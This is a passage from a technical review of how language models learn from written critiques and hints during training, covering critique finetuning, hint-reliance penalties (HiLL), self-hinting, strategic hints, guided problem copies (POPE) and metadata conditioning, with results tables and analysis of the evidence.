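| AIME24, trained on DeepMath (%) | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| LitBench (1 to 10) | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (1 to 10) | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Feedback prediction did best on the puzzles and on MATH500. It solved about fifteen more puzzles out of 200 than self-distillation on Knights and Knaves and on Shortest Path. That difference is probably more than chance, although each score comes from a single training run. On MATH500, it added 4.4 and 5.8 points to multi-turn GRPO, about two to three times what self-distillation added. Self-distillation did better on both writing tests.

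Song and colleagues suggest that critiques are easier to predict for mathematics and puzzles because the feedback on these tasks is "more subjective", apparently a slip for "more objective". This explanation is reasonable. A cell in a grid is either open or blocked, but two good critics of a story may object to different things, and the model cannot predict which objection it will get.

The critic had about thirty times as many parameters as the model, so some of the gain may come from imitating a stronger model's text, whatever that text is about. Song and colleagues tested self-distillation with one-sentence verdicts in place of critiques, but they did not run the same test for feedback prediction. Their results therefore do not show how much of the gain depends on the explanation of the error.

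### Critiques that the model writes for itself

A model that has learned to predict critiques can also criticize its own answers when answering questions. Song and colleagues tested this on Knights and Knaves and on MATH500, with up to five rounds in which the model criticized its latest answer and wrote another. For these runs, they no longer ended training episodes at the first correct answer. They also tried rewarding the model's own critiques according to the revisions that followed. In mathematics, this reward alone barely changed how much the model improved over the rounds. With feedback prediction added, the model improved clearly more, but the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

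After the model was trained to predict the feedback, its score on first attempts at Knights and Knaves was 88.0%, up from 35.2% with multi-turn GRPO. On these puzzles, then, it needed neither an outside critic nor a critique of its own before it could answer well. The gain on first attempts was much smaller in mathematics, where the model may have further skill that appears only after it has criticized an answer.

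The multi-round scores do not show how much the critiques themselves contribute, because Song and colleagues did not also test plain retries or critiques written for other answers. Even if the model relies on its own critiques, it needs extra computing time, but not continued feedback from a person.

### Finetuning on critiques alone

Critiques can improve first attempts without reinforcement learning. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, took 50,000 questions and answers, mostly on mathematics and science, from a collection drawn from educational websites. GPT-4o criticized the answers and judged about 56% of them correct. The researchers then finetuned models to maximize log π(c | x, y). The models practised only criticizing answers, but the tests required them to answer questions directly.

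| Average over six mathematics tests | Before finetuning | Best result from finetuning on answers | Finetuned on critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3% | 24.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4% | 38.2% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8% | 50.4% | 57.1% |

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was finetuned on answers, it did best with answers written by GPT-4o. Both the answers and the critiques came from a stronger model, so access to such a model's text cannot explain the critiques' advantage. Training on critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini still brought the average to 52.0%, and training on shorter critiques from GPT-4o brought it to 55.2%. Training on critiques worked even though about a fifth of the fifty that Wang and colleagues checked by hand contained mistakes.

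They also tested whether the finetuned model did better when it criticized its own answers, and it did slightly worse. At the same sampling temperature, a setting for how random the output is, it solved 78.8% of MATH problems directly, 77.2% when it criticized and corrected its solution in one pass, and 77.9% when it could criticize and retry up to eight times. It sometimes missed errors or rejected correct solutions. This is good evidence that training on critiques can improve a model's first attempts without making it depend on writing them.

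### Later tests of the idea

Studies from 2026 test the general idea with different tasks, critics and training methods, so they do not replicate Song and colleagues' experiment. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared critiques with corrections most directly in *Beyond Corrected Actions*. They trained agents, models that act over many steps, to handle customer requests under an airline's or a shop's rules and to buy items in a simulated online store. Gemma 4 31B reviewed every step the agents took and wrote a critique and a corrected action for each wrong step.

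Zeng and colleagues trained one copy of each agent to take the corrected action. They gave another copy the wrong step and a stock message that it was wrong, and trained it to write only the critique. Neither copy received critiques during testing. The copy trained on critiques did better in all eight combinations of model and task, by 6.3 points on average, although its lead was under one point in two of them. The largest lead was in the online store, where Nemotron 3 Nano 4B succeeded 54.8% of the time after training on critiques and 31.6% after training on corrected actions. Part of the difference might have come from including the mistake in training, so they also trained copies that were given the mistake and the message but learned only the corrected action. These copies scored 5.0 points lower on average than the copies trained on critiques.

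The reviewer could see reference actions and grading criteria that the agents never saw. When Zeng and colleagues withheld this information from the reviewer, the three smaller agents' success at customer service after training on both critiques and corrections was 7.5 points lower on average. Critiques from a better-informed reviewer can therefore improve an agent that lacks the information, presumably because they point out mistakes that the agent could have recognized from the rules and the conversation.

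Critiques had a smaller advantage when Gemma 4 31B reviewed its own steps. Training on them beat training on corrected actions by 2.7 points in customer service and 0.8 points in the online store. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, also found modest gains from self-written critiques. They finetuned reasoning models only on critiques that reached the right verdict or answer. A 7-billion-parameter model's average over four tests rose from 58.5% to 61.7%, compared with 59.1% after finetuning on its own correct answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's average rose only from 42.0% to 42.5%.

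In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) removed both the outside critic and the filter. Their agent tried to fix a software problem, wrote an explanation of how the attempt had gone, and was trained only on that explanation. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks, Qwen3.5-4B rose from 44.2% to 49.2%, compared with 48.0% for GRPO. That is a lead of only six tasks, but a 9-billion-parameter model beat GRPO by fifteen, scoring 58.8% against 55.8%.

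Light and colleagues suggest that training on an explanation can change a model's actions because it also updates the weights that produce the model's internal representations of the recorded attempt. The model uses those representations to predict the explanation. Consistent with this, the training made 32% of the correct steps in old attempts more probable, but only 21% of the incorrect ones. Under GRPO, the shares were about equal, at 44% and 45%.

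They also trained the agent on single tasks that it had failed in all 64 initial attempts, so GRPO would have had no signal to train on. After forty updates, the agent solved one of these tasks 1.75% of the time and another 3.29% of the time. These rates are low, and the agent was tested on the same tasks it trained on, but they support the theory's claim that a model can learn from written feedback before it receives any reward.

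## Measuring how much a correct answer relies on a hint

Light and colleagues' agents learned from their own explanations of tasks they had failed 64 times in a row. When a model keeps failing a question, trainers can also add a hint so that the model solves it some of the time, which again gives GRPO both right and wrong answers to compare. But the model's success may then depend on the hint. In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose hint reliance as a measure of this risk and train a second model to write hints that keep it low.

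### Why trainers add hints

If each answer is right with probability p, a group of G answers includes both right and wrong ones with probability:

- s = 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

With eight answers, s is 99% when p is 0.5 but only 7.7% when p is 0.01. Training seldom repeats a question often enough to make up for this. Xia and colleagues ran 500 updates with 128 questions per update, which covered the 15,000 training questions about four times. A question with a 1% success rate had a more than 70% chance of never getting a correct answer.

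Such questions can make up much of a training set. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.2-3B never correctly answered 40.2% of the questions during training with plain GRPO. For Qwen2.5-7B, a stronger model, the figure was 10.3%. A hint that raised the success rate on one of these questions to about half would make nearly every group of sampled answers to it useful.

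### The measure and its bound

Let h be a hint for the task x, and let y be an answer, including its working. The reliance of y on the hint is:

- reliance(y) = log π(y | x, h) − log π(y | x)

If the model writes an answer with probability 0.02 when it has the hint and 0.005 when it doesn't, the reliance is log 4, or about 1.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A reliance of zero means the hint made no difference to the answer's probability. Xia and colleagues score a hint by averaging the reliance of the correct answers the model writes with that hint in its prompt.

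They give the example of a model that fails to simplify an expression. A hint to try factoring suggests a strategy the model might have found on its own. A hint that x² − 5x + 6 equals (x − 2)(x − 3) does the factoring for the model, so a correct answer that uses it should rely more on the hint than one that uses only the suggestion to factor.

Reliance also appears in self-distillation, with a critique in place of the hint. Song and colleagues tried and then dropped an importance weight equal to exp(−reliance). Summing the token scores in SDPO over a whole answer gives that answer's reliance on the feedback.

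Reliance is related to success rates by an exact identity. Write p_h for the probability of a correct answer with the hint and p for the probability without it. Let P_h(y) and P(y) be the probabilities of a particular answer among correct answers only, with and without the hint. For any correct answer:

- π(y | x, h) = p_h · P_h(y)
- π(y | x) = p · P(y)

Dividing the first line by the second and taking logarithms gives:

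- reliance(y) = log(p_h / p) + log(P_h(y) / P(y))

The first term is the same for every answer. The average of the second, over correct answers written with the hint, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of correct answers. Therefore:

- average reliance = log(p_h / p) + KL(P_h ‖ P)

The divergence is never negative, so the average reliance is at least log(p_h / p). Rearranging gives the bound:

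- p ≥ p_h · exp(−average reliance)

Suppose a hint raises the success rate from 1% to 50% and the divergence is 2 nats. The average reliance is log 50 + 2, or 5.91 nats, and the bound is 0.5 · exp(−5.91), or about 0.14%. The model's true success rate without the hint, 1%, is higher than the bound by a factor of exp(2), or about seven, so the whole gap comes from the divergence.

### What the bound supports

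The bound concerns the success rate that the model already has without the hint, and its derivation does not involve training. It therefore does not fully support Xia and colleagues' conclusion that lower reliance means a stronger guarantee that success with the hint will transfer to the question alone. Substituting the identity into the bound gives p ≥ p · exp(−KL), which is true of any hint. For example, a hint to read the question carefully might leave every probability unchanged. Reliance on it would then be zero and the bound would be exact, but the hint would not have helped the model find a correct answer.

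The gain from training also depends on how well it carries over to prompts without the hint, which the bound leaves out. The update makes successful answers more probable while the hint is in the prompt, so it can improve first attempts only through the shared weights. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Off-Context GRPO* that this kind of training optimizes a different objective from unaided success, and that carry-over is an empirical matter. They construct a toy case in which the policy that does best with guidance is useless without it. Low reliance on the hint plausibly still helps. If an answer is almost as probable without the hint, the model can already produce it from the question alone, and a small update may be enough to make it common.

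Reliance also has to be high on the questions that most need hints. If the hint raises the success rate to 50%, the identity sets these minimums:

| Success rate without the hint | Lowest possible average reliance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 nats |
| 1% | 3.9 nats |
| 0.1% | 6.2 nats |
| 0.01% | 8.5 nats |

A high value may therefore show only that the question is hard. Comparing hints for the same question is more informative, because p is then fixed. Even then, a hint can score lower either because the correct answers it leads to are closer to those the model would write unaided, which is desirable, or because it helps less often. The minimum score is 1.4 nats lower for a hint that brings the success rate to 12.5% than for one that brings it to 50%.

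An average can also hide the answers that account for most of the success without the hint. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the average of exp(−reliance) over correct hinted answers is exactly p / p_h. The bound replaces this with exp(−average reliance), which can be far smaller. In an invented example, 4% of the correct hinted answers have a reliance of 0.7 nats and the rest have 10 nats. The average reliance is 9.6 nats, and with p_h at 0.5 the bound on p is about 1 in 30,000. The true success rate without the hint is 1%, and nearly all of it comes from answers like the 4%. The exact formula would give this rate with enough samples, but a sample of four correct answers would include at least one of these only about 15% of the time.

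In training, Xia and colleagues divide each answer's reliance by its number of tokens, so that long answers do not score higher just for being long. The bound does not hold for this per-token reliance. If every answer in the worked example had 500 tokens, 5.91 nats would become about 0.012 nats per token. The formula would then give a minimum success rate of 0.5 · exp(−0.012), or 49%, when the actual rate is 1%.

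Without the division, the bound can be too low to be informative. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on physics problems, with hints that described each problem's physical setup. Correct answers relied on these hints by 400 to 580 nats. Since exp(−400) is about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, the bound shows only that the unaided success rate is above a number indistinguishable from zero. Yang concludes that the bound gives no reason to expect transfer.

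In the identity, log(p_h / p) could account for no more than 13.8 of those nats even if the model succeeded only once in a million attempts without the hint. The other 386 or more would come from the divergence, which adds up small differences over thousands of tokens. These differences need not all reflect mathematical or physical content. For example, Xia and colleagues noticed that introducing a hint with words such as "Here is a hint" raised reliance, because the model began its answers with "Given the hint", which is improbable without a hint, whatever reasoning follows. They therefore place the hint directly after the question, without an introduction.

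### A hint-writer with a penalty on reliance

The method built on this measure, called HiLL, trains two models together. One is the reasoner, the model that trainers want to improve. The other is a hint-writer, which they discard after training. Each round works as follows:

1. The reasoner answers each question eight times. If all the answers are wrong, the question goes to the hint-writer.
2. The hint-writer reads the question, one of the wrong answers and a reference solution, and writes four hints of up to three sentences each. Its instructions forbid it to reveal the final answer or any computed values.
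3. The reasoner answers the question eight more times with each hint.
4. Each hint receives a reward, and the answers written with the best hint replace the eight failures.
5. GRPO updates the reasoner on these answers, with the hint in the prompt, and updates the hint-writer by comparing the rewards of the four hints.

Because the hint-writer sees a recent mistake, its hints can change as the reasoner improves. The reward for a valid hint is:

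- s · exp(−max(r, 0) / T)

Here s is the probability of a mixed group, calculated from the share of the eight answers that were right, and r is the average reliance per token. The temperature T sets how severe the penalty is, and Xia and colleagues set it to 0.3. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, s is zero and so is the reward. A hint that breaks the rules gets a reward of −0.2.

With one correct answer in eight, s is 0.66, and with four it is 0.99. The weaker hint therefore gets the higher reward only if its reliance is lower by at least 0.12 nats per token, which is 60 nats over an answer of 500 tokens. In the worked example, the total reliance of 5.91 nats would reduce the reward by only about 4%. The penalty is mild and affects only the choice of hints. The reasoner's own update does not favour answers that it could have written without a hint.

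The penalty kept reliance low, as intended, whereas reliance rose steadily during training without it. With the penalty, the hints also became shorter and contained fewer equations. One question was to find the curve traced by the intersection of two moving lines. The hint-writer trained with the penalty used 18 words to suggest expressing the intersection through a parameter and then eliminating the parameter, and the reasoner succeeded in one of eight attempts. The hint-writer trained without the penalty used 108 words to define the coordinates and say which equations to write, and the reasoner succeeded in three of eight.

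The paper's second pair of examples is less reassuring because the hint written with the penalty nearly gives away the answer. The question gives the four sides of a trapezoid and asks for its shorter diagonal, which is exactly 25. The hint says that the result is "just above 25", which is slightly wrong. It also mentions a triangle with sides 14, 12 and 10, although the reasoner was supposed to work out the 12 by subtracting 21 from 33.

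Dividing by length means that leaks of this kind barely lower the reward. Suppose that a hint reveals the final answer and raises the probability of one token from 1% to 99%, but does not change the probabilities of the other tokens in a 500-token answer. The reliance is then 4.6 nats, or 0.009 per token, and the reward falls by about 3%. Yet giving a student only the final answer was the most harmful kind of feedback in the critique-guided distillation experiments. The measure therefore needs a separate check for leaks, and the trapezoid hint suggests that HiLL's instructions and rules do not catch all of them.

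### Results without hints

Xia and colleagues tested the reasoners on six sets of mathematics problems without any hints, so the scores measure single-turn performance. They averaged the scores over sixteen answers to each problem.

| Average mathematics score (%) | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.8 | 37.8 |
| Plain GRPO | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| Trained hint-writer, no penalty | 23.7 | 42.7 |
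| Trained hint-writer, with penalty | 24.6 | 44.2 |

Training with hints therefore improved unaided answers more than plain GRPO did, even though every update on a hinted answer kept the hint in the prompt. The complete method beat GRPO by 2.7 points on the smaller model and 3.1 on the larger. The penalty accounts for a third of the gain on the smaller model and about half of the gain on the larger. It also helped on two tests outside mathematics, raising the average from 34.5% to 35.3% for Llama and from 49.2% to 51.0% for Qwen.

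The comparison with and without the penalty is the most trustworthy, because Xia and colleagues ran both versions themselves, using the same data and number of updates. Across the two models and six mathematics tests, the penalty gave the higher score in eleven of twelve cases. But the paper gives one score per version and no spread across repeated runs, so a lead of 0.9 points could partly be luck.

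Both versions also benefit from how the researchers chose which checkpoint to report. They tested the reasoner every 50 updates and kept the most accurate checkpoint, so each score is the best of about ten. The paper does not mention using separate problems to choose the checkpoint. Picking the best of ten raises scores above what a fresh test would show, especially for methods whose accuracy fluctuates. Although the plain GRPO scores come from a different study, Liao and colleagues selected checkpoints in the same way there, so the selection does not obviously favour either side.

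HiLL's extra computation makes its comparison with GRPO harder to interpret. All the methods had the same number of updates, but each HiLL update took about 3.8 times as long as a GRPO update on Llama and 2.6 times as long on Qwen, which needed fewer hints because it failed fewer questions completely. With 3.8 times the computation, GRPO could sample about thirty answers to each question instead of eight. That would raise the chance of a mixed group from 7.7% to 26% for a question with a 1% success rate, but only to 0.3% for one with a 0.01% success rate, so hints have a clear advantage on the hardest questions. Xia and colleagues did not run GRPO with a matching budget, so their results do not show how much of the gain over GRPO would remain.

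A second group later tested HiLL on a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, in *Teach to Learn* (2026), which proposes a competing method. The model averaged 4.49% on nine mathematics tests before training, 5.39% after GRPO and 5.74% after HiLL. HiLL did better than GRPO, as in the original study, but the scores are so low that the difference means little.

The benefit of the penalty is better evidence that the penalty works than that the bound explains why, though Xia and colleagues take it as confirmation of their bound. Besides lowering reliance, the penalty made hints shorter, less explicit and probably less helpful, and any of these changes might have made the reasoner solve more of the problem itself. All three values of T they tried beat the version without a penalty, which makes a lucky setting less likely but does not show which change caused the benefit. A penalty on the length of hints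 would be a useful comparison. A more direct test would measure reliance on each of many hints, train on each hint separately, and check whether low reliance predicts a larger rise in success on the question alone.

Some evidence suggests a weak relationship. *Teach to Learn* found that updates from hinted answers were often nearly at right angles to updates from unhinted ones, in which case an improvement in one does almost nothing for the other. The measurement averages over whatever hints the model had at the time, so it doesn't show whether updates from low-reliance hints are better aligned. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) found that GRPO with hints learned its training tasks faster than plain GRPO but did worse on the tasks that differed most from them. HiLL's gains outside mathematics suggest the opposite.

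### Applying the measure to critiques

The proof of the identity uses nothing specific to hints, so the identity also holds when the added text is a first attempt y₀ and a critique c₀. Reliance would then be the average of log π(y₁ | x₀, y₀, c₀) − log π(y₁ | x₀) over correct revisions y₁. In the bound, p would be the success rate of first attempts and p_h the success rate of revisions written after critique c₀. A trainer could calculate reliance by computing each revision's log-probability twice, once with the task, first attempt and critique in the prompt and once with the task alone.

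The difficulty is that this number mixes two influences. A revision usually repeats much of the first attempt, and repeated text is highly probable when the original is in the prompt. Reliance would therefore be high even if the critique said nothing useful. Splitting it into two parts solves this:

- due to the critique: log π(y₁ | x₀, y₀, c₀) − log π(y₁ | x₀, y₀)
- due to the first attempt: log π(y₁ | x₀, y₀) − log π(y₁ | x₀)

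The parts add up to the total. The first part compares a revision after the critique with a plain retry. It should be large when the critique lists every cell of a path and smaller when the critique contains only the comment that an argument is circular. However, the bound on first attempts applies only to the total. The total would also be high for a revision that opens by apologizing for an earlier mistake, since a first attempt has no mistake to apologize for. Trainers could reduce this effect by asking for a revision that reads as a fresh answer.

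Xia and colleagues did not test critiques, but their hint-writer is close to a critic. It identifies what went wrong in a failed answer and writes a hint, and the reasoner receives only the hint, not the failed answer. Presenting critiques the same way would remove the first attempt from the prompt, so the original measure could be used without the split.

The part due to the critique could also help test whether critiques that reveal less of the answer lead to more carry-over. If two critiques of the same first attempt produced correct revisions equally often, the success rates would cancel out, and any difference in reliance would come from how far each critique moved the correct revisions away from those the model would write by itself. The total over the answer would be safer than the average per token, because averaging can hide the effect of a single decisive number among hundreds of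 ordinary words.

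## Limiting and withdrawing help during training

Xia and colleagues used a penalty on hint reliance to control what a hint contains. Trainers can also decide which questions come with help, how much help each gets, and whether the help stops before training ends.

### Hints only after every attempt fails

Liao and colleagues give each question a hint level from 0 to 3, where level 0 means no hint. The model writes its own hints by turning a reference solution into a plan, and higher levels reveal more of the solution. Each time a question comes up in training, the algorithm takes these steps:

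1. The model answers the question without a hint, usually eight times.
2. If every answer is wrong, it writes a level-1 hint and answers again with the hint in the prompt.
3. The level keeps rising until at least one answer is right or the level reaches 3.
4. GRPO updates the model on the last group of answers, with the hint, if there was one, still in the prompt.

Because the search always restarts at level 0, the model gets no hint on a question if at least one of its unaided answers is right. Help therefore fades without a schedule. On Llama-3.2-3B, the number of questions that needed a hint fell during training. A version that uses less compute sets the level once per pass through the data. It raises the level if fewer than 35% of the answers were right and never lowers it, so a question can keep its hint after the model has stopped needing it.

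These are average scores on six mathematics tests, taken without hints:

| Accuracy (%) | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 21.9 | 41.1 | 68.7 |
| Self-hinting, cheaper version | 23.0 | 41.9 | 68.9 |
| Self-hinting | 23.9 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

The full self-hinting method beat plain GRPO by 1.2 to 2.0 points. On Qwen2.5-7B it took 2.3 times as long to train, while a faster version took 1.2 times as long. On Llama, self-hinting cut the share of training questions that never produced a correct answer from 40.2% to 30.0%. On Qwen3 this share fell only from 1.3% to 1.0%, yet the score rose by 1.3 points, so getting correct answers to these questions can't explain the whole gain. Hints also help when the model happens to give only wrong answers to a question it can sometimes solve, and the extra computation may contribute too.

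Liao and colleagues compared several rules on about 4,500 very hard questions, using Qwen3-4B. Giving every question a level-2 hint led to an average of 58.3%, compared with 59.2% for the adaptive rule. Without hints, accuracy improved only slightly and then declined, which they attribute to overfitting on the few questions the model could solve. Hints that the model wrote during training also worked better than hints it had written beforehand, by 2.0 points even when each question had ten different prewritten hints.

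### Hints from an outside teacher

*Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, to write three kinds of hint for each problem: a key concept or formula, an outline of the solution, and a concrete calculation step. The model being trained gets no hints for the first 15% of training, because it soon learns to solve many of the problems it fails at the start. After that, when every answer in the group sampled for a problem is wrong, the algorithm gives the model hints in order from abstract to concrete until one leads to a correct answer. That answer replaces one of the wrong answers in the group.

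The resulting group mixes answers to prompts with and without the hint. The update makes the correct answer more probable only when the prompt includes the hint, and for the plain question it only makes the wrong answers less probable. Liao and colleagues object to this mixing because answers to different prompts are then measured against the same average.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 28.8% over seven sets of mathematics problems after training with their method, compared with 26.1% after plain GRPO. When Liao and colleagues ran the same method on their data, scores were slightly lower than with plain GRPO for Llama-3.2-3B (21.5% against 21.9%), Qwen2.5-7B (41.0% against 41.1%) and Qwen3-4B (68.5% against 68.7%).

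Several differences could explain this. Liao and colleagues used hints from GPT-5.2 and did not filter the training questions by difficulty, whereas Zhang and colleagues removed the easy ones. Liao and colleagues were also testing a competitor to their own method, and matched only the batch size and the number of updates. But the original gain on Llama was fragile, because a change of four problems in total across the three smallest tests accounts for more than 60% of the rise in the average. It is therefore uncertain whether Scaf-GRPO improves on plain GRPO for this model.

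### Strategic hints that leave out the answer

Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts*, also wait until every attempt has failed before helping, but their hints give a general strategy and no part of the solution. They compared this method, called HINT, with BREAD, an earlier method that starts the model partway through a correct solution, at a point chosen so that some attempts succeed and others fail. They tested all the models without hints on four sets of mathematics problems.

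| Average accuracy (%) | Plain GRPO | Partial solutions (BREAD) | Strategic hints | Strategic hints with weighted updates (HINT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.9 | 39.9 | 42.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.0 | 30.4 | 32.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 11.8 | 12.1 | 12.8 |

Strategic hints did better than partial solutions on all three models, though only by 0.3 points on Llama before the weighting. Wang and colleagues also observed that training with partial solutions made the reward rise quickly while accuracy on MATH-500 stalled, a pattern that dependence on help would produce. The advantage of strategic hints was largest on the hardest problems in MATH-500, where the model trained with HINT solved 66.4% and the models trained with plain GRPO and with BREAD each solved 58.2%.

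HINT also improved the average on three tests outside mathematics. The largest gain was for Llama, which rose from 43.1% with plain GRPO to 48.2%. But the untrained Llama scored 0% on all three, though guessing should earn some points on multiple-choice questions. It probably wasn't giving its answers in the expected format, so some of the improvement may have come from learning that format.

Unlike self-hinting and Scaf-GRPO, HINT removes the hint from the prompt when it calculates the update, as Song and colleagues' self-distillation does with the critique. To keep answers that are very improbable without the hint from making the updates erratic, HINT multiplies the update for each hinted group by a weight:

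- weight = (a · exp(−u / τ))^λ

The method calculates each group's weight by comparing each token's probability under the model being trained with its probability when the model wrote the answer. In the formula, a is the share of the update that comes from tokens whose two probabilities are close, u measures how much the remaining small differences vary, and τ and λ are settings. Groups with many large or uneven differences count for less. The weighting added 0.7 to 1.6 points, so the method achieved most of its gain over plain GRPO without it.

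Liao and colleagues found the opposite when they removed the hint from the update in their own method. On the 4,500 hard questions, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 56.5%. Zhang and colleagues also report that removing the hint made training unstable. Removing it may be more disruptive for very hard questions because correct answers to them may depend more on the hint. The studies used different models, questions and hints, so they don't settle which kind of update is better.

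### Guided and unguided copies of a problem

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) put two copies of every hard problem into the training data, one plain and one with the opening of a solution, usually written by a person. A problem counted as hard if Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed it in all 128 attempts. The researchers looked for the shortest opening from which the model could reach the answer at least once. If no opening worked, they used a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. They told the model to study the partial solution and complete it. They never phased out this guidance, but half of the training on hard problems took place without it.

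They explain why guided success should carry over to unaided attempts by treating a half-written solution as a position from which the model may or may not be able to finish. From the start of a hard problem, nearly every attempt fails and earns no reward. The supplied opening puts the model in a better position, where some attempts succeed, and reinforcement learning teaches it how to finish from there. The unaided model then only has to reach one of these good positions instead of discovering a whole solution, and when it does, the reward also reinforces the steps that led there.

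The unaided model may never write anything like the human opening, so it might not be able to use what it learned with guidance. Qu and colleagues think two abilities solve this problem. Skill at following instructions lets the model build on text it would not have written itself. Models that reason at length also tend to check earlier steps, backtrack and start again, so guided answers often return to positions near the beginning of the problem, which the unaided model can reach. The researchers argue that two positions can be close in the model's internal representation even when the words differ, which would let the unaided model apply what it learned.

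They tested this account by changing one instruction. They told the model to use the partial solution without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning it, and to begin with the next step. This should discourage the model from going back over the early steps and so weaken carry-over. The model trained with this instruction solved more hard problems with guidance than the model trained with the normal instruction, but fewer without guidance.

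This is good evidence, because a change that just disrupted training should have lowered both scores. It also directly shows that a few words in the training prompt can make a model more dependent on help. But backtracking may not be the reason, because an answer that begins in the middle of a solution is very unlikely as a reply to the plain question. Making such answers more likely might therefore do little for that question in any case.

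All the scores below are for problems given without guidance. The hard problems are the ones used in training, while the AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 competition problems were new to the model.

| Training data | Hard problems, single attempts (%) | Hard problems, at least one success in 16 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | HMMT 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| 256 hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
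| Hard problems with guided copies | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| Hard problems with guided copies and 1,000 easy ones | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

The first two columns of scores measure whether a model that practised a problem with guidance can later solve it alone. Guided copies raised the share of these problems solved at least once in sixteen attempts by nearly ten points. When training used only hard problems, guided copies also raised scores on new problems, by 3.5 points on AIME and 6.8 on HMMT.

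Without guided copies, adding easy problems lowered success on the hard problems from 13.6% to 2.2%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving on problems that already earn rewards at the expense of problems that earn none. Guided copies prevented most of this loss. On AIME, however, the easy problems produced nearly all of the improvement, and guidance added only another 0.1 points, compared with 3.4 on HMMT, which is harder.

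Human solutions were much less useful as text to imitate. Finetuning on the complete solutions gave only 2.0% on the hard problems and 33.9% on AIME, where the model had scored 48.1% before finetuning. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the solutions being too unlike what the model itself writes, an explanation similar to the one Chen and colleagues gave for programs.

### Removing the help before training ends

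Trainers can also withdraw help on a fixed schedule. A clear example comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed the address of the source website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training and left the addresses out for the last 10%. Their main model, with 1.6 billion parameters, read 144 billion tokens in the first phase and 16 billion in the second. They trained it to predict the documents but not the addresses.

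With this schedule, the model averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% after ordinary training on the same amount of text. Ordinary training needed 50% more text to reach 56.7%. Scores on four of the tests show what happened when the researchers kept the addresses until the end:

| Accuracy without addresses (%) | Ordinary training | Addresses throughout | Addresses for 90%, then none |
|---|---|---|---|
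| ARC-Easy | 75.1 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 42.7 | 28.8 | 44.1 |
| HellaSwag | 66.7 | 61.5 | 67.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 46.0 | 42.6 | 51.2 |

A model that had always seen addresses in training did worse than the ordinary model when they were missing, by almost 14 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The final phase more than made up for the loss on all four tests. The model could still use addresses afterward. When Gao and colleagues put a suitable invented address before each test question, its average score rose from 56.7% to 57.2%, while the ordinary model improved by only 0.1 points.

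An address tells a model what kind of text to expect, so the model doesn't have to infer this from the text itself. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports a drawback in models trained on artificial languages with known rules. Models trained with labels for the kind of text were worse at inferring it from a short prompt than models trained without them, but did as well when the prompt was longer.

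The lesson for hints is limited. A model can learn from every document, with or without an address, but in reinforcement learning, a final phase without hints teaches the model nothing about questions it still always fails.

Research on human motor skills offers a precedent for reducing help. In a 1984 review, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter argued that frequent feedback guides people during practice but can leave them dependent on it, and so worse at later tests without feedback. Winstein and Schmidt supported this in 1990 with experiments in which people practised a lever movement. Those who received feedback on about half of their attempts, and less often as practice continued, did better on a delayed test without feedback than those who received it every time. Later work cast doubt on how general the effect is. For example, Wulf, Shea and Matschiner found in 1998 that people learning a more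 complex movement on a ski simulator benefited from feedback on every attempt.

### Five ways of supplying what a model lacks

Yang's physics experiment, in which correct answers relied very heavily on the hints, tested gradual withdrawal of help and four other ways of supplying it. The model had trouble setting up problems, which means choosing the physical principle and the relevant quantities before doing any algebra. Of the 120 failures that Yang classified, 42% were errors of setup or concept, and less than 2% were calculation errors.

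With the problem's setup in the prompt as help, at least one of four answers earned some credit on 57.8% of the 116 problems, up from 34.5% without it. A different problem's setup added only 1.7 points, so the benefit came from the setup's content.

Yang trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on physics problems, including 160 that it almost never solved, and tested it without help on 87 other hard problems. The baseline is plain reinforcement learning, which raised the average score on the test problems from 16% to 26%. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

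| How Yang supplied the setup | Effect during training | Difference from plain reinforcement learning on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Hint in the prompt, gradually withdrawn | Share of setup claims stated rose from 55% to 92% | +0.9 points (−1.4 to +3.2) |
| Correct hinted answers in place of failed ones | Success on those problems rose from 12% to 59% | −5.2 points (−7.6 to −3.0) |
| Reward for first writing out a correct setup | Correctness of the setups rose from 29% to 45% | −3.6 points (−6.0 to −1.5) |
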